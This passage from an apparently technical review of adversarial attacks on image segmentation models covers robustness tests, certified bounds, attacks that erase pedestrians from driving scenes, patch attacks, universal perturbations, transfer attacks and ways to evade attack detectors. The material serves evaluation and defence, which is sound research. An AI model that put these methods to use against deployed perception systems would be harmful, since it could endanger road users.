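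The robust backbone reduced training by a factor of about six on Pascal VOC and about four on ADE20K. The table gives pixel accuracy and mIoU under SEA for a UPerNet model trained with a five-step attack.

| Backbone | Epochs | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 128 | 68.0%, 26.1% | 52.2%, 12.8% | 24.6%, 3.3% |
| Robust | 32 | 68.8%, 25.2% | 56.2%, 13.7% | 30.6%, 5.0% |
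| Robust | 128 | 70.5%, 31.7% | 55.5%, 17.2% | 26.4%, 4.9% |

Training four times longer from the robust backbone improved the results on clean images and the mIoU at 4/255, but lowered pixel accuracy at 8/255. Even the best of these models loses most of its mIoU at 8/255.

On Pascal VOC at 8/255, Croce and colleagues report a pixel accuracy of 71.7% and an mIoU of 34.6% for UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. Halmosi and colleagues attacked the published weights with their ten attacks and got 71.84% and a pooled mIoU of 32.79%. These results agree closely, even though the two groups prepared the images differently and used different sets of attacks, so the larger set found little that SEA had missed.

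They disagree about the image-wise mIoU, which fell from 74.07% to 13.20%. Halmosi and colleagues conclude from this drop that even these models can't be considered significantly robust. They attribute it to size bias, meaning the loss of small objects.

Their supplementary results show that this explanation is incomplete. One attack in the battery barely changed the UPerNet model's pixel accuracy (92.75% to 92.37%) and lowered its pooled mIoU only from 72.09% to 69.07%, but its image-wise mIoU fell to 20.02%, which accounts for almost nine tenths of the total fall. The supplement appears to mislabel this attack. The same Cityscapes scores appear under different attack names in the main text and the supplement, and matching them suggests that the attack is clipped DAG.

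A score of 20% is too low for lost objects to explain. Suppose an image contains background and one object class, and the attack erases the object from the prediction while background keeps an IoU of 0.92. The image's score is then (0.92 + 0) / 2, or 46%. The average can fall to 20% only if it includes several more classes with an IoU near zero. Stray pixels would add these classes if the model assigned them to classes absent from the image. The drop in accuracy corresponds to about 1,300 pixels in a typical image of 350,000, which is enough to add several classes. A difference in how the code scored clean and attacked images could have the same effect, and the paper doesn't discuss either possibility.

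The 13.20% therefore makes the attack look more destructive than it is on a typical segmentation, while the many background pixels inflate the 71.7%. The accuracy on object pixels, which fell from 86.4% to 53.0%, is easier to interpret. By that measure, PIR-AT gives substantial robustness, but the model still misclassifies almost half of the object pixels under an attack with a budget of 8/255.

### EroSeg-AT and short tests

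DDC-AT's history is a reason to check how researchers tested any newer defence. Song and colleagues report gains from EroSeg-AT, their name for training with EroSeg, under three attacks: CW, named after an attack on image classifiers by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, and PGD with 10 and 20 updates. They did not use SEA, ALMA prox or a long attack with any of the stronger losses.

The table gives the mIoU of DeepLabV3 models on Pascal VOC at 8/255. The two defended models trained on seven-step attacks.

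| Training | No attack | CW | PGD, 10 updates | PGD, 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.23% | 12.91% | 8.60% | 5.50% |
| SegPGD | 67.94% | 52.26% | 36.86% | 24.55% |
| EroSeg-AT | 71.49% | 54.62% | 39.88% | 26.59% |

EroSeg-AT's score drops by a third between 10 and 20 updates. It is still falling steeply when the test ends, so it is hard to predict from the last column where it would settle after 300 updates.

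Results on the ordinary model help gauge how strong the three tests here are. All three leave it with an mIoU above 5%, whereas Halmosi and colleagues reduced ordinary DeepLabV3 models to 0.00% at the same budget. Song and colleagues had a stronger attack, EroSeg, which brought ordinary models below 3% in ten updates, but they don't report using it against the models trained with EroSeg-AT.

The step size may also have weakened the tests. Song and colleagues set a parameter α to 0.001 but don't define it. If α is the step size for PGD, as is usual, and the attack starts from the original image, 10 updates can change a colour value by at most 2.6/255 and 20 updates by at most 5.1/255. Neither test would reach the stated budget of 8/255, and the second would allow twice as much change as the first, which would help to explain why the score drops so much between them.

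Like the 12 models whose scores Halmosi and colleagues reduced to almost zero, EroSeg-AT models are trained on both clean and attacked images. Song and colleagues trained a DeepLabV3 with three-step SegPGD, and it kept an mIoU of 20.49% on Pascal VOC under 20 updates of PGD. The comparable model that Halmosi and colleagues trained kept 0.01% under ten attacks. The two models were trained separately, but the contrast shows that a model could score above 20% in this kind of test and still have almost no robustness. EroSeg-AT may still be an improvement, and running SEA on its trained models would be the obvious way to find out.

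### Gradient masking

SEA and the ten-attack battery are both vulnerable to gradient masking, because all their attacks follow the model's gradients. In gradient masking, a defence's gradients point such attacks in the wrong direction, so the model looks robust when it isn't.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image enters the network. A value of 119 becomes 112, and a value of 121 becomes 128, so changing the original value by 2 can change the network's input by 16, which helps the attacker. But the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD receives a gradient of zero and leaves the image unchanged. The model's measured accuracy under attack therefore does not drop.

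An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and apply it only when running the model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used this kind of substitution to break several published defences for image classifiers. Croce and colleagues point to segmentation defences that use an autoencoder or a Wiener filter to remove perturbations before the image reaches an ordinary model. The developers of these defences tested them only with limited attacks, and stronger attacks have defeated similar defences for classifiers.

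A black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, can reveal gradient masking because it doesn't need gradients. AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers, combines three gradient-based attacks with a black-box one. SEA has no black-box attack. Croce and colleagues say that designing an efficient one for segmentation is a separate research problem, and they warn that SEA may overestimate the robustness of defences that mask gradients. They think this is unlikely for adversarially trained models.

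They did make one relevant check by computing perturbations on other models and applying them to a Segmenter trained with PIR-AT on ADE20K. If gradient masking were protecting this model, perturbations from a model with reliable gradients might do more damage than a direct attack. The table gives pixel accuracy under each attack, compared with 69.1% without an attack.

| Source of the perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
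|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Segmenter | 68.8% | 68.6% | 68.3% |
| Segmenter with adversarial training from an ordinary backbone | 66.3% | 63.1% | 57.4% |
| Direct attack with SEA | 55.3% | 33.3% | 8.9% |

The direct attack is far stronger than the transferred one at every budget, so this check gives no sign of masking. But it covers only one model, and the failure of a transferred perturbation doesn't rule out a different one that would succeed. The strongest evidence against severe masking is that SEA succeeds at 12/255, which it could hardly have done with useless gradients. Even so, SEA may not find the worst perturbation at 4/255.

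### Certified lower bounds

Better attacks can only lower the upper bound on a model's robustness. Proving that a model withstands every perturbation requires a certificate, and the main way to obtain one for large segmentation models is randomised smoothing. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed the standard version for image classifiers in 2019.

The method turns an existing model into a smoothed one. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the model on each copy, and returns the most frequent prediction. If the model predicts a class with a probability of at least τ under noise with standard deviation σ, the smoothed model's prediction can't change as long as the l2 norm of the perturbation is below

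R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, on a colour scale from 0 to 1, and τ = 0.75, the certified radius is 0.25 × 0.674 = 0.17. The guarantee doesn't depend on gradients, so masking can't affect it.

Marc Fischer, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev (2021) adapted this to segmentation in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*. The main problem was again the number of pixels. The method estimates τ from a limited number of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 0.1% per pixel, a full Cityscapes image could have about 2,100 false certificates.

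Statistical corrections for multiple tests keep the chance of even one false certificate in the image at 0.1%. The simplest correction divides 0.1% by the number of pixels. Certifying a pixel at τ = 0.75 would then require 75 noisy copies that all agree, compared with 25 for a single prediction. In practice some copies disagree, so the method needs more. Fischer and colleagues also let the smoothed model abstain at pixels where the vote is too close, such as those near object boundaries, so that one unstable pixel doesn't prevent the others from getting a certificate.

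Later work makes the certificates more useful without removing their main limitation. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Othmane Laousy and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before segmenting it, which makes the votes more accurate. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Alaa Anani and colleagues, 2024) certifies a broader class where the exact one is unstable. A pixel whose predicted label alternates between "car" and "truck" can then be certified as "vehicle" instead of getting no certificate.

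These certificates cover far smaller perturbations than the attacks in this field use. A perturbation that changes each of D colour values by ε has an l2 norm of ε√D. A 473 by 473 crop has 671,187 colour values, so a certified l2 radius of 0.17 guarantees robustness only to l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.05/255. For a full Cityscapes image, the limit is 0.017/255. ALMA prox needed a median perturbation of 0.24/255 to break the ordinary DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes, about 14 times as much. The comparison is rough because the certificate applies to a smoothed model and the attack to an ordinary one.

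Adding enough noise to close the gap would leave hardly anything in the image recognisable. Certifying 1/255 on the crop requires a radius of 3.2. Even if the model predicted the same class on 99.9% of the noisy copies, the noise would need a standard deviation slightly larger than the whole colour scale.

Part of the gap comes from certifying each pixel separately, which assumes that the attacker can use the entire perturbation against that one pixel. A real attacker has to use the same perturbation against all the pixels at once. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt et al., 2023) uses this constraint to prove stronger guarantees for the number of pixels that stay correct.

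Randomised smoothing gives no useful lower bound on the robust UPerNet model's worst-case pixel accuracy on Pascal VOC at 8/255. Researchers have established only that this accuracy lies between 0% and 71.7%.

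## What makes an attack hard to notice

An attack can leave traces in the image, the predicted segmentation map, and the model's confidence at each pixel. Most papers limit only the change to the image. An attack that is hard to notice in one of these places can be obvious in another, and a driving system can also check whether the predicted scene makes sense and whether the model's confidence is unusually high or low.

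### What a budget says about visibility

The l-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single colour value, but people also notice the pattern the changes form. Adding 8 to every colour value makes an image slightly brighter. Alternately adding and subtracting 8 from pixel to pixel, like a chessboard, has the same norm of 8/255 but covers a smooth sky with fine grain. Changing one colour value from 0 to 255 has the largest possible norm, yet it produces only one coloured dot among two million pixels.

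The usual budget of 8/255 is a convention, which Halmosi and colleagues adopt as "general practice" without testing it on human observers. *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that changes of this size are always invisible. Bonnet and colleagues attacked image classifiers with a version of PGD that limits the l2 norm. On an ordinary model, changes with a root mean square of 0.2 to 0.5 colour steps were imperceptible. Fooling an adversarially trained model took 7 to 10 steps in some of the worst cases, where the perturbation was plainly visible. A PGD attack that moves every colour value by the full 8/255 has a root mean square of 8 steps, but the comparison is loose because an l2 attack can concentrate larger changes in one part of the image.

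Few attacks on segmentation models use a norm other than l-infinity. Rony and colleagues mention one by Utku Ozbulak and colleagues, which minimises the l2 norm and targets medical image segmentation. It fixes the balance between perturbation size and damage in advance, which leads to large perturbations. The original ALMA attack on classifiers can also minimise a perceptual measure, but ALMA prox minimises the l-infinity norm.

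For perceptual measures on segmentation images, the clearest figures come from backdoor attacks. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) compares poisoned training images with the originals by three measures:

- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 20 · log₁₀(255 / r) decibels, where r is the root mean square change in colour steps. Higher values mean a smaller change.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images.
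- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the features that a neural network extracts from both images, and equals 0 for identical ones.

The attacks proposed in the paper have a PSNR between 35.03 and 52.27 dB, which corresponds to a root mean square change of 4.5 down to 0.6 colour steps. PSNR and SSIM don't always agree. An older backdoor attack, IBA, has a high SSIM but a PSNR of only 24.53 dB, or about 15 steps, and leaves visible residue.

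The same formula gives a PSNR of 30.1 for a test-time attack that changes every value by 8/255, which is lower than the PSNR of the weakest of the paper's attacks. A perturbation of 0.24/255, the median for ALMA prox on Cityscapes with DeepLabV3+, has a PSNR of at least 60.5. Like the l-infinity norm, however, PSNR doesn't distinguish the brighter image from the chessboard, since both score 30.1.

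An attack can also put its changes where people are least likely to see them. In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) fit the perturbation to the image, keeping it smooth on flat areas but allowing it to be noisy on texture and sharp across edges. They tested this on classifiers. In a street scene, an attack that must change the prediction at every pixel has to do so on the flat road and sky as well as on the textured trees and façades.

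### What rounding does to a change of 0.24/255

A perturbation of 0.24/255 changes a red value of 120 to 120.24. An 8-bit file stores only whole numbers, so saving the image rounds the value back to 120. If no colour value has moved by more than 0.24, they all round back, and the saved file is identical to the unattacked image, so the model makes its ordinary prediction.

Rony and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Rounding erases any perturbation below 0.5/255, including their typical untargeted result for DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes. Their targeted attack on the same model, with a median of 1.15/255, would survive in a distorted form. Changes of 1.15/255 and 0.6/255 would both become 1/255, and a change of 0.4/255 would disappear.

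The smallest change an 8-bit image can store is 1/255, so we cannot use the difference between a model that breaks at 0.24/255 and one that breaks at 0.51/255 to compare their robustness to attacks delivered as ordinary image files. ALMA prox reduced mIoU to 2.1% at 0.55/255, but an 8-bit image within 1/255 of the original might not do the same damage, because it can change each 8-bit value only by −1, 0 or +1.

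An early paper on classifiers, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), ignores the whole-number constraint during the search, rounds the result, and repairs any loss of quality by changing one colour value at a time. The repair never failed in the paper's experiments, but trying each of the 6.3 million colour values in a Cityscapes image once would take 6.3 million runs of the model.

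Most later work left the step out. Bonnet and colleagues looked at 25 conference papers from 2019 on adversarial attacks and found that 88% produced arrays of decimal numbers instead of images. They remark that checking whether the input consists of whole numbers would block most of these attacks. An attacker with a private copy of the model can feed it any number, but an attack on the real system has to arrive as an image the system can read.

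They also propose a better way to round. Their method can round each changed value down or up to a whole number, so a change of +0.24 becomes either 0 or +1. It computes one gradient and ranks the values by how much damage a full step would add relative to the extra distortion. It then searches for the smallest distortion that still fools the model, halving the range of candidates each time. This search needed at most 18 runs of the model on ImageNet images. Against an ordinary classifier, FGSM with this rounding did as well as FGSM without rounding, while plain rounding removed every FGSM perturbation below half a colour step.

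On a full Cityscapes image, the search would need about 23 runs, which is negligible compared with the 500 passes of ALMA prox. Moving 24% of the values by a full step gives the same average change as moving all of them by 0.24. The norm would rise to 1/255, and the root mean square change would double from 0.24 to 0.49 steps. However, 99% of the pixels might not stay wrong, because ALMA prox leaves many of them only just across the decision boundary. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) notes that rounding can push such cases back into the true class even when the attack has only one prediction to keep wrong.

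There are simpler ways around the problem:

- **Whole steps.** PGD moves every value by the same step, so with a step size of 1/255 or 2/255 and a start at the original image it produces only whole numbers. Adaptive versions that halve the step lose this property.
- **Larger budgets.** Rounding shifts a value by at most half a step, which matters little at 8/255. *Walking on the Edge* found almost no difference for attacks with large distortions.
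- **Finer file formats.** Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DMS*, point out that PNG files can store 16 bits per colour value and that TIFF and OpenEXR can store decimals. In a 16-bit file, a change of 0.24/255 is about 62 steps. This helps only if the target system accepts such files and keeps the precision.

Zhu and colleagues also propose rounding along the gradient, and report that it preserves attacks on classifiers better than rounding to the nearest integer, truncating or rounding up. Attacks are harder to preserve in a JPEG, because its compression changes the values again after rounding.

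### Believable segmentation maps

An untargeted attack that causes a model to misclassify 99% of the pixels in a driving scene has to change the labels of nearly all the road and sky. A crude plausibility check could catch most such attacks, for example by requiring some road directly in front of a moving car.

An attack that aims for a believable map does much less of this damage, because the map has to share many pixels with the true one. Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, used the segmentation of one Cityscapes training image as the target for the whole validation set. Only around 50% of pixels were wrong, which they attribute to the overlap between the target and the true maps, since most street scenes have road and buildings in similar places. The attacker may also need a larger perturbation, as ALMA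 prox did for its smoothed street map on Cityscapes.

A fixed map is believable only for a single image. If a moving car's map stayed the same from frame to frame, comparing frames would expose the attack. Erasing or inserting objects avoids this, because the rest of the map still changes with the real scene.

Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, built an attack around this idea. They train a second network, the generator, to turn each image into a perturbation with a budget of 10/255. The attacked model stays fixed during training and supplies the gradients. Afterwards, a perturbation takes one run of the generator instead of a new search. The attack has three goals:

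1. **Remove people.** Each person or rider pixel should get the model's second most likely class. Chen and colleagues chose this as a fast substitute for finding the class of the surroundings.
2. **Insert people.** The pixels inside a mask taken from another source should become "person".
3. **Move people.** The attack removes the real people and inserts false ones elsewhere.

The generator also has a branch that learns ordinary segmentation, on the theory that attacking and segmenting an image require the same knowledge of the scene. Without this branch, the share of person pixels removed on Cityscapes fell from 74.71% to 62.87%.

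The table gives the results against FCN-8s, an early segmentation network, on three datasets of street scenes. Each cell lists the share of target pixels that changed as planned, then the share of other pixels that kept their class.

| Goal | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary Vistas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove people | 74.71%, 91.40% | 66.56%, 97.09% | 68.39%, 96.41% |
| Insert people | 91.27%, 92.76% | 68.69%, 92.46% | 78.67%, 88.62% |
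| Move people | 67.73%, 88.74% | 66.54%, 90.58% | 56.07%, 85.42% |

Inserting people worked better than removing them on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the attack doesn't have to fit the new pixels to their surroundings.

In these results, the attack is less stealthy than its name suggests. If people fill 1% of a 1,024 by 512 Cityscapes image, the attack removes 74.71% of their pixels by changing about 3,900 predictions, but it also changes about 44,600 others by accident. About a quarter of the person pixels keep their class, and fragments of people remain in the example images. The attack of Fischer and colleagues, which optimises each image separately, did better on both counts at a similar budget, although against a different network.

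A generator with 531 million parameters, about twice as many as the attacked model, raised the removal rate on Cityscapes from 74.71% to 96.34%. Chen and colleagues don't report the share of preserved pixels for that result, so it isn't clear whether the rest of the scene stayed intact. They measured only these success rates, not whether a person or an automatic check would notice the attack.

Attackers can choose how to balance changing some pixels' labels against preserving the rest. The class-erasing attack of Metzen and colleagues weights the loss on the pixels to change by ω and the loss on the pixels to preserve by 1 − ω. If the attack is meant to erase people and they fill 1% of the image, ω = 0.5 gives the preserved pixels 99 times as much total weight, and the two groups balance at ω = 0.99. A higher ω erases people more completely but risks more accidental changes elsewhere.

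### Detecting attacks by the model's confidence

A believable map can still have unusual probabilities. The table repeats the three-class road pixel example from the beginning and adds the pixel's entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one class has probability 1 and grows as the probabilities become more even.

| State of the pixel | Logits for road, sidewalk, car | Prediction | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
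| Not attacked | 6, 4, 1 | road | 0.40 |
| Just past the decision boundary | 4.5, 5, 1 | sidewalk | 0.72 |
| Pushed far past it | 1, 9, 1 | sidewalk | 0.01 |

An attack that stops as soon as a pixel's predicted class changes leaves the model less certain about that pixel than it was on the clean image, while an attack that continues past that point makes it more certain.

*Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) detects attacks using differences in the model's uncertainty between clean and attacked images. For each pixel, the detector computes the entropy, the total probability of all classes except the predicted one, and a measure of the gap between the two most likely classes. It averages each measure over the image and also uses the average probability of each class, giving 22 features for Cityscapes. The detector needs only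 the model's output, so it adds almost no computing time.

They tried four detectors on these features. One sets a threshold on the average entropy, and two learn what clean images look like and flag outliers. The fourth is a logistic regression trained on clean images and on images from a single weak attack, a targeted iterative FGSM with a budget of 2/255. They then tested it on other attacks:

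- FGSM and iterative FGSM with budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, either untargeted or with the model's least likely class as the target at each pixel
- an attack that makes the model predict the map of another image
- an attack that erases people
- a patch attack

The best detection accuracy reached 100% for some combinations of attack and model. Targeted attacks were easier to detect than untargeted ones, with an accuracy above 80% on every model. Maag and Fischer suggest this is because forcing the least likely class changes the probabilities more. That target also produces an absurd segmentation map, so the results for targeted attacks provide little evidence about how detectable an attack would be if it aimed for a believable map.

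The class-erasing attack is a better test of stealth. It left only about 15% of the pixels wrong on DeepLabV3+, including errors the model makes without an attack, and the regression still classified 96.89% of the images correctly. But its budget was 25.5/255, more than three times the usual one. With a smaller budget, it might have been harder to detect or failed to erase the people.

Untargeted iterative FGSM was strong yet hard to detect. It often made the model predict a few classes over large areas with high confidence, as in the last row of the table. Cross-entropy encourages this because the attack can keep increasing the loss on pixels that are already misclassified. The regression was trained on a targeted attack that raises uncertainty, so it may have associated low uncertainty with clean images.

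Maag, Resner and Fischer extended the test to five models and more attacks, including PGD, DAG and ALMA prox. Detection accuracy averaged 89.36% across attacks and models. Detection was generally less reliable on the two transformers, where the attacks also did less damage. Untargeted iterative FGSM remained difficult to detect.

When the attacks all targeted the same street map on DeepLabV3+, the minimal-perturbation attacks were easier to detect than PGD from the model's confidence, although their changes to the image are harder to see. ALMA prox and DAG reproduced the map but left the model uncertain in some areas, while PGD produced large areas of confident predictions. This fits the way the attacks work, since pushing a pixel far past the decision boundary would make the perturbation larger than necessary.

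The reported accuracies are somewhat optimistic because each uses whichever of 40 thresholds gave the highest accuracy on the tested images, while a real system has to fix its threshold in advance. False alarms are a bigger problem. Both papers measure how many attacks the detector finds when it wrongly flags 5% of clean images. At ten images per second, a 5% rate produces one false alarm every two seconds. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, a detector with that rate that caught 90% of attacks would raise about 55 false alarms for every attack it caught.

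### Attackers who know the detector

Both papers assume that the attacker can read the segmentation model but not the detector. If the detector leaks, the attacker can include it in the attack loss:

maximise over δ: L(x + δ) − λ · s(x + δ)

where s is the detector's score for "attacked" and λ sets how much evasion matters. The entropy and the other features are smooth functions of the probabilities almost everywhere, and so is logistic regression, so PGD can compute this gradient in the same backward pass. Evasion would cost the attacker some damage but hardly any extra computing time.

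Averaging entropy over the image makes detection easier to evade. Suppose clean images have an average entropy of 0.10. An attack that leaves half the pixels at 0.01 and the other half at 0.19 has the same average, although both halves look abnormal. Maag and colleagues also tried a small network that takes the whole entropy map as input. It could detect such a pattern, but it is also differentiable, so an attacker could try to optimize against it.

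Neither paper tests its detector against an attack optimised to evade it. Maag and colleagues mention orthogonal PGD, which Oliver Bryniarski and colleagues designed in 2022 to evade detectors of adversarial examples, but they don't run it. The reported detection rates therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it.

The same objection applies to other detectors. One compares a model's results on different tasks, and another compares the results of several models, on the assumption that an attack will disturb them differently. Halmosi and colleagues consider such methods useful in practice but not "hard defenses", because an attacker can optimise one perturbation against all the tasks or models at once. They also cite attacks by Cai and colleagues that produce consistent scenes in order to pass plausibility checks.

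### Patches

People can see the patch in a patch attack, but they may not recognise it as an attack. The attack can change colour values by any amount, but only inside a small region, such as a poster at the roadside. A 200 by 200 pixel patch covers 7.6% of a 1,024 by 512 image. The l-infinity norm of the change can be as high as 255/255, so the usual limit on that norm doesn't apply.

A patch can affect predictions elsewhere in the image because the model uses the context around each pixel. *Indirect Local Attacks* exploited this by perturbing one region to cause errors in a much larger one. In 2022, Federico Nesti and colleagues developed a patch attack for driving scenes that is meant to work in the physical world, where the camera's distance and angle keep changing. According to Maag and Fischer, the optimisation includes these changes so that one patch works across a range of viewpoints.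 The attack also uses an extended version of the pixel-wise cross-entropy loss.

A patch changes colours by a large amount, so rounding affects it far less than it affects a change of 0.24/255. But the patch's effect varies with the model. When Maag and Fischer ran the attack of Nesti and colleagues on two networks, the share of pixels it made the network misclassify was 36.11 percentage points higher for BiSeNet than for DDRNet. The detector also worked better on BiSeNet, presumably because the attack did more damage there.

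A patch attack is confined to one region of the image, so a defender who covers that region removes the patch. Demasked smoothing, by Maksym Yatsura and colleagues, masks regions of the image and fills them in with an inpainting model before segmentation. This would not help against an ordinary perturbation, which affects the whole image. The 2024 work on attention refinement is another defence designed against patches.

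The table compares the main design choices. The damage and detection results come from different models and budgets, so they show tendencies but cannot be used to rank the choices.

| Design choice | Damage | In the image | In the predicted map | In the confidence pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted iterative FGSM | Most pixels wrong at larger budgets | Depends on the budget; 8/255 may be visible | Absurd scene | Often too confident; hard for the tested detectors |
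| Least likely class as target | Most pixels wrong at larger budgets | Depends on the budget | Absurd scene | Very uncertain; easier to detect |
| Smallest perturbation, fixed street map | About half the pixels wrong | About 1/255; rounding distorts it | Believable in one image, suspicious in a video | Uncertain in places; easier to detect than PGD |
| Erasing people | Few pixels wrong, but dangerous ones | 10/255 to 25.5/255 in the attacks described here | Believable, apart from fragments and stray changes | Up to 96.89% detection accuracy, at 25.5/255 |
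| Local patch | Varies greatly between models | Plainly visible, but can pass for a poster | Errors can spread beyond the patch | Easier to detect where the damage is greater |

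## Attacks without access to the model, and one perturbation for many images

A white-box attack needs the target model's weights and a new search for a perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is computed once and can be added to any image. A black-box attack doesn't need the target model's weights, because the attacker either computes the perturbation on another model or learns from the target model's outputs. These alternatives are all less damaging or less precise.

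### One perturbation for many images

Metzen and colleagues produced the first universal perturbations for segmentation in 2017. It wasn't clear beforehand that any existed, since one pattern has to control overlapping predictions in thousands of different scenes. They optimise the perturbation Ξ on m training images at once:

Ξₙ₊₁ = Clip( Ξₙ − α · sign( (1/m) Σₖ ∇ₓ L(xₖ + Ξₙ, tₖ) ) )

where xₖ is a training image, tₖ is its target map, α is one colour step and Clip keeps every change within the budget. Each update averages the gradients of all m images, so it needs m forward-backward passes. The loss ignores pixels that already have their target class with a probability above 0.75, which leaves more influence to the others.

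They attacked FCN-8s on Cityscapes images scaled down to 1,024 by 512 pixels. The attack ran for 60 updates with one of two goals:

- **Fixed scene.** The model should output the same street map for every image. The perturbation was trained on all 2,975 training images.
- **No pedestrians.** The model should replace pedestrians with their surroundings and leave the rest of the map alone. This used the 1,700 training images that contain pedestrians.

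The table gives the results. For the fixed scene, success is the share of pixels that match the target map.

| Budget | Fixed scene, training images | Fixed scene, new images | Pedestrian pixels hidden, new images | Other pixels preserved, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.9% | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5/255 | 82.0% | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10/255 | 92.7% | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20/255 | 97.2% | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

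The fixed-scene perturbation works almost as well on new images as on the training images. Its texture follows the target map, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the map has buildings and fences. The network produces a segmentation much like the target even when its input is the perturbation alone.

The labels of different street scenes overlap so much that a large share of pixels would match the target without any attack, so the 60.9% at 2/255 overstates the attack's effect.

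Perturbations that hide pedestrians carry over less well to new images. At 10/255, the perturbation hid 100% of the pedestrian pixels in the training images and 92% in new ones. To limit this overfitting, Metzen and colleagues repeat one 512 by 512 pattern across the image, which halves the number of values to optimise. They also give the pedestrian pixels a weight of 0.9999 in the loss. With an unweighted loss, the perturbation hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels but preserved 96% of the others.

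The loss of precision is large. If pedestrians fill 1% of the image, hiding 92% of their pixels changes about 4,800 predictions, while the attack also changes the predictions for 14% of the remaining pixels, or about 72,700. That is about 15 unintended changes for every intended one, compared with three or four for the per-image attack of Fischer and colleagues at the same budget.

### When the training cost pays off

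Computing a universal perturbation with 60 updates takes 178,500 passes for 2,975 images and 102,000 for 1,700. If a per-image attack needs k passes for each image, a universal perturbation computed from m images takes less computation once it is applied to more than 60m/k images.

| Per-image attack | Passes per image | Break-even, fixed scene | Break-even, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dozen steps, as in Fischer and colleagues | 12 | 14,875 images | 8,500 images |
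| As many updates as the universal attack | 60 | 2,975 images | 1,700 images |
| One long run | 300 | 595 images | 340 images |
| ALMA prox | 500 | 357 images | 204 images |

A camera taking ten images per second records 8,500 images in about 14 minutes and 204 in about 20 seconds. For a researcher testing a model on the 500 Cityscapes validation images, using one perturbation for all of them would save no computation compared with a short per-image attack, and would give a weaker result.

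A better reason to use a universal perturbation is speed during an attack. Rony and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds per pass for their largest model, so a dozen passes take about four seconds, far too long for live video. Adding a stored pattern takes almost no time, and the attacker doesn't need to run the model or see the image first.

The pattern also works to some extent outside the setting it was made for. On CamVid, another dataset of street scenes, the fixed-scene perturbation turned 78% of the pixels into the target class. Applied to a PSPNet instead of FCN-8s, it ruined the segmentation but didn't produce the target scene. The model's intersection over union with the true labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the overlap with the target map was only 9.5%.

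### Why perturbations transfer badly

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a model they own, called the surrogate, and uses it against the victim model. The PSPNet result above is an example.

In early experiments, *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) trained three networks with the same architecture from different random starting weights, and found that targeted perturbations made for one rarely worked on another. The paper suggests this is because the networks had learned to use spatial context differently.

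In *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) attribute poor transfer between models to scale. Segmentation models combine features at several scales to recognise both near and distant objects, and each architecture does so differently. A perturbation that fits one model's scales can therefore fail on another model, or on the same model after resizing. An attacked image that reduced PSPNet's mIoU to 2.17% left it at 64.0% when shrunk to half size. Shrinking also averages neighbouring pixels, which would weaken any fine-grained perturbation, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

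Their remedy, dynamic scaling, resizes the image and its labels by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 before each of 1,000 updates. The table gives mIoU on Pascal VOC for attacks with a budget of about 8/255, using a PSPNet surrogate with a ResNet-50 backbone. The fixed-scale attack stops after five updates because more updates made it fit the surrogate too closely.

| Victim | No attack | Fixed scale | Dynamic scaling |
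|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 78.55% | 5.09% | 2.07% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 78.17% | 6.57% | 2.56% |
| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 79.11% | 37.06% | 16.10% |
| DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 80.55% | 38.98% | 18.57% |
| FCN-8s, VGG16 | 69.10% | 44.17% | 19.95% |

The backbone affects transfer much more than the decoder, the part that turns features into a segmentation map. Changing the decoder from PSPNet to DeepLabV3 barely weakened the attack, while changing the backbone from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 weakened it by more than 30 points. This is probably because developers usually start from the same published backbone weights, which would also explain why networks with the same architecture but different starting weights showed so little transfer. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives little protection if the model uses a well-known backbone.

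### Borrowing from attacks on classifiers

*Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines three techniques that improve transfer between image classifiers. At each update, the attack randomly resizes and pads the image, smooths the gradient with a blur filter, and adds the result to a running total of earlier gradients. This total, called momentum, keeps the attack from following quirks of the surrogate model. The attack makes ten updates with a budget of 8/255.

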